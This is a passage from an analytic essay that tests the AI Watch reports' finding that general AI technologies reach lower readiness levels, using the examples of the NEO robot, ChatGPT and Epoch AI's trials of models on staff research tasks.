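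Household robots have advanced least. The 2022 AI Watch report rated a robot that does many chores at TRL 1 and predicted that progress on single tasks, such as folding laundry, would come first. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for general housework, with deliveries planned for 2026 and remote human operators to help with chores it had not learned. As a working machine, NEO is well beyond TRL 1. Although it is on sale, it has not reached TRL 9 as an autonomous cleaner, because it still needs an operator for some chores. Its development also did not follow the predicted order, since 1X went straight to a general-purpose robot.

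### Does generality still cost readiness?

ChatGPT looks like a counterexample to the reports' main finding, that narrow technologies reach high TRLs and general ones do not. It was general from the start and reached mass use within months. Many narrow products now also depend on general models that were developed first. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to sell train tickets can restrict an existing language model to that task.

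AI Watch gives a reason for this in its closing chapters. A specialised system brings a smaller return on research spending than one with many uses, and a small gain across many devices usually earns more than a large gain in a few. AI Watch used this to explain why general technology would matter once it was ready, but it is also a reason for companies to pay for general technology first.

Language models undermine the expectation that the gap will be large and that developers will cross it one level at a time. They cannot refute the finding in its strict form, because the levels are nested, so the curve can flatten but cannot rise.

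A defender of the reports can reply that a TRL 9 rating shows that a technology is in use but is little evidence of its reliability, since the rubric sets no minimum accuracy. On this view, a general assistant can be at TRL 9 and still be much less dependable than a narrow product at the same level.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested something close to this by giving models its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the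 test. The JRC authors also worried about training for the test when they discussed using benchmarks to assign TRLs.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), on every task all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

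This supports the reply, since more than a billion people use such systems and the best of them still can't do a research organisation's work to the standard it expects of its staff. But the trial covers only one demanding employer and a few tasks, and it tests whether a model could replace an employee, which most users don't ask a model to do. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Mollick holds a similar view, based on personal use. He considers the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says the remaining gaps no longer come down to simple errors or invented facts.

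The reply also creates a problem for the method, because no product could then count against the finding that more general systems are less ready. Generality levels usually cover robustness as well as the range of tasks, so one can always explain a general product's failures by saying that it has only mastered a narrower level. ChatGPT would then be at TRL 9 for conversation and somewhere lower for dependable professional work, which would fit the finding. Any fault in another product would likewise be a reason to add a more general level at which that product is less ready.

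Assessors can avoid this problem by setting the levels and the pass mark before they look at the product. One level could be "answers questions on any subject for a user who checks the answers", where general assistants are at TRL 9. Another could be "completes office research to an employer's standard without supervision", where Epoch's results suggest that no current model has reached TRL 9. Both levels are very general, but they differ in how much a person still has to check. The 2022 charts measure this for cars, using the SAE levels, but not for language models.
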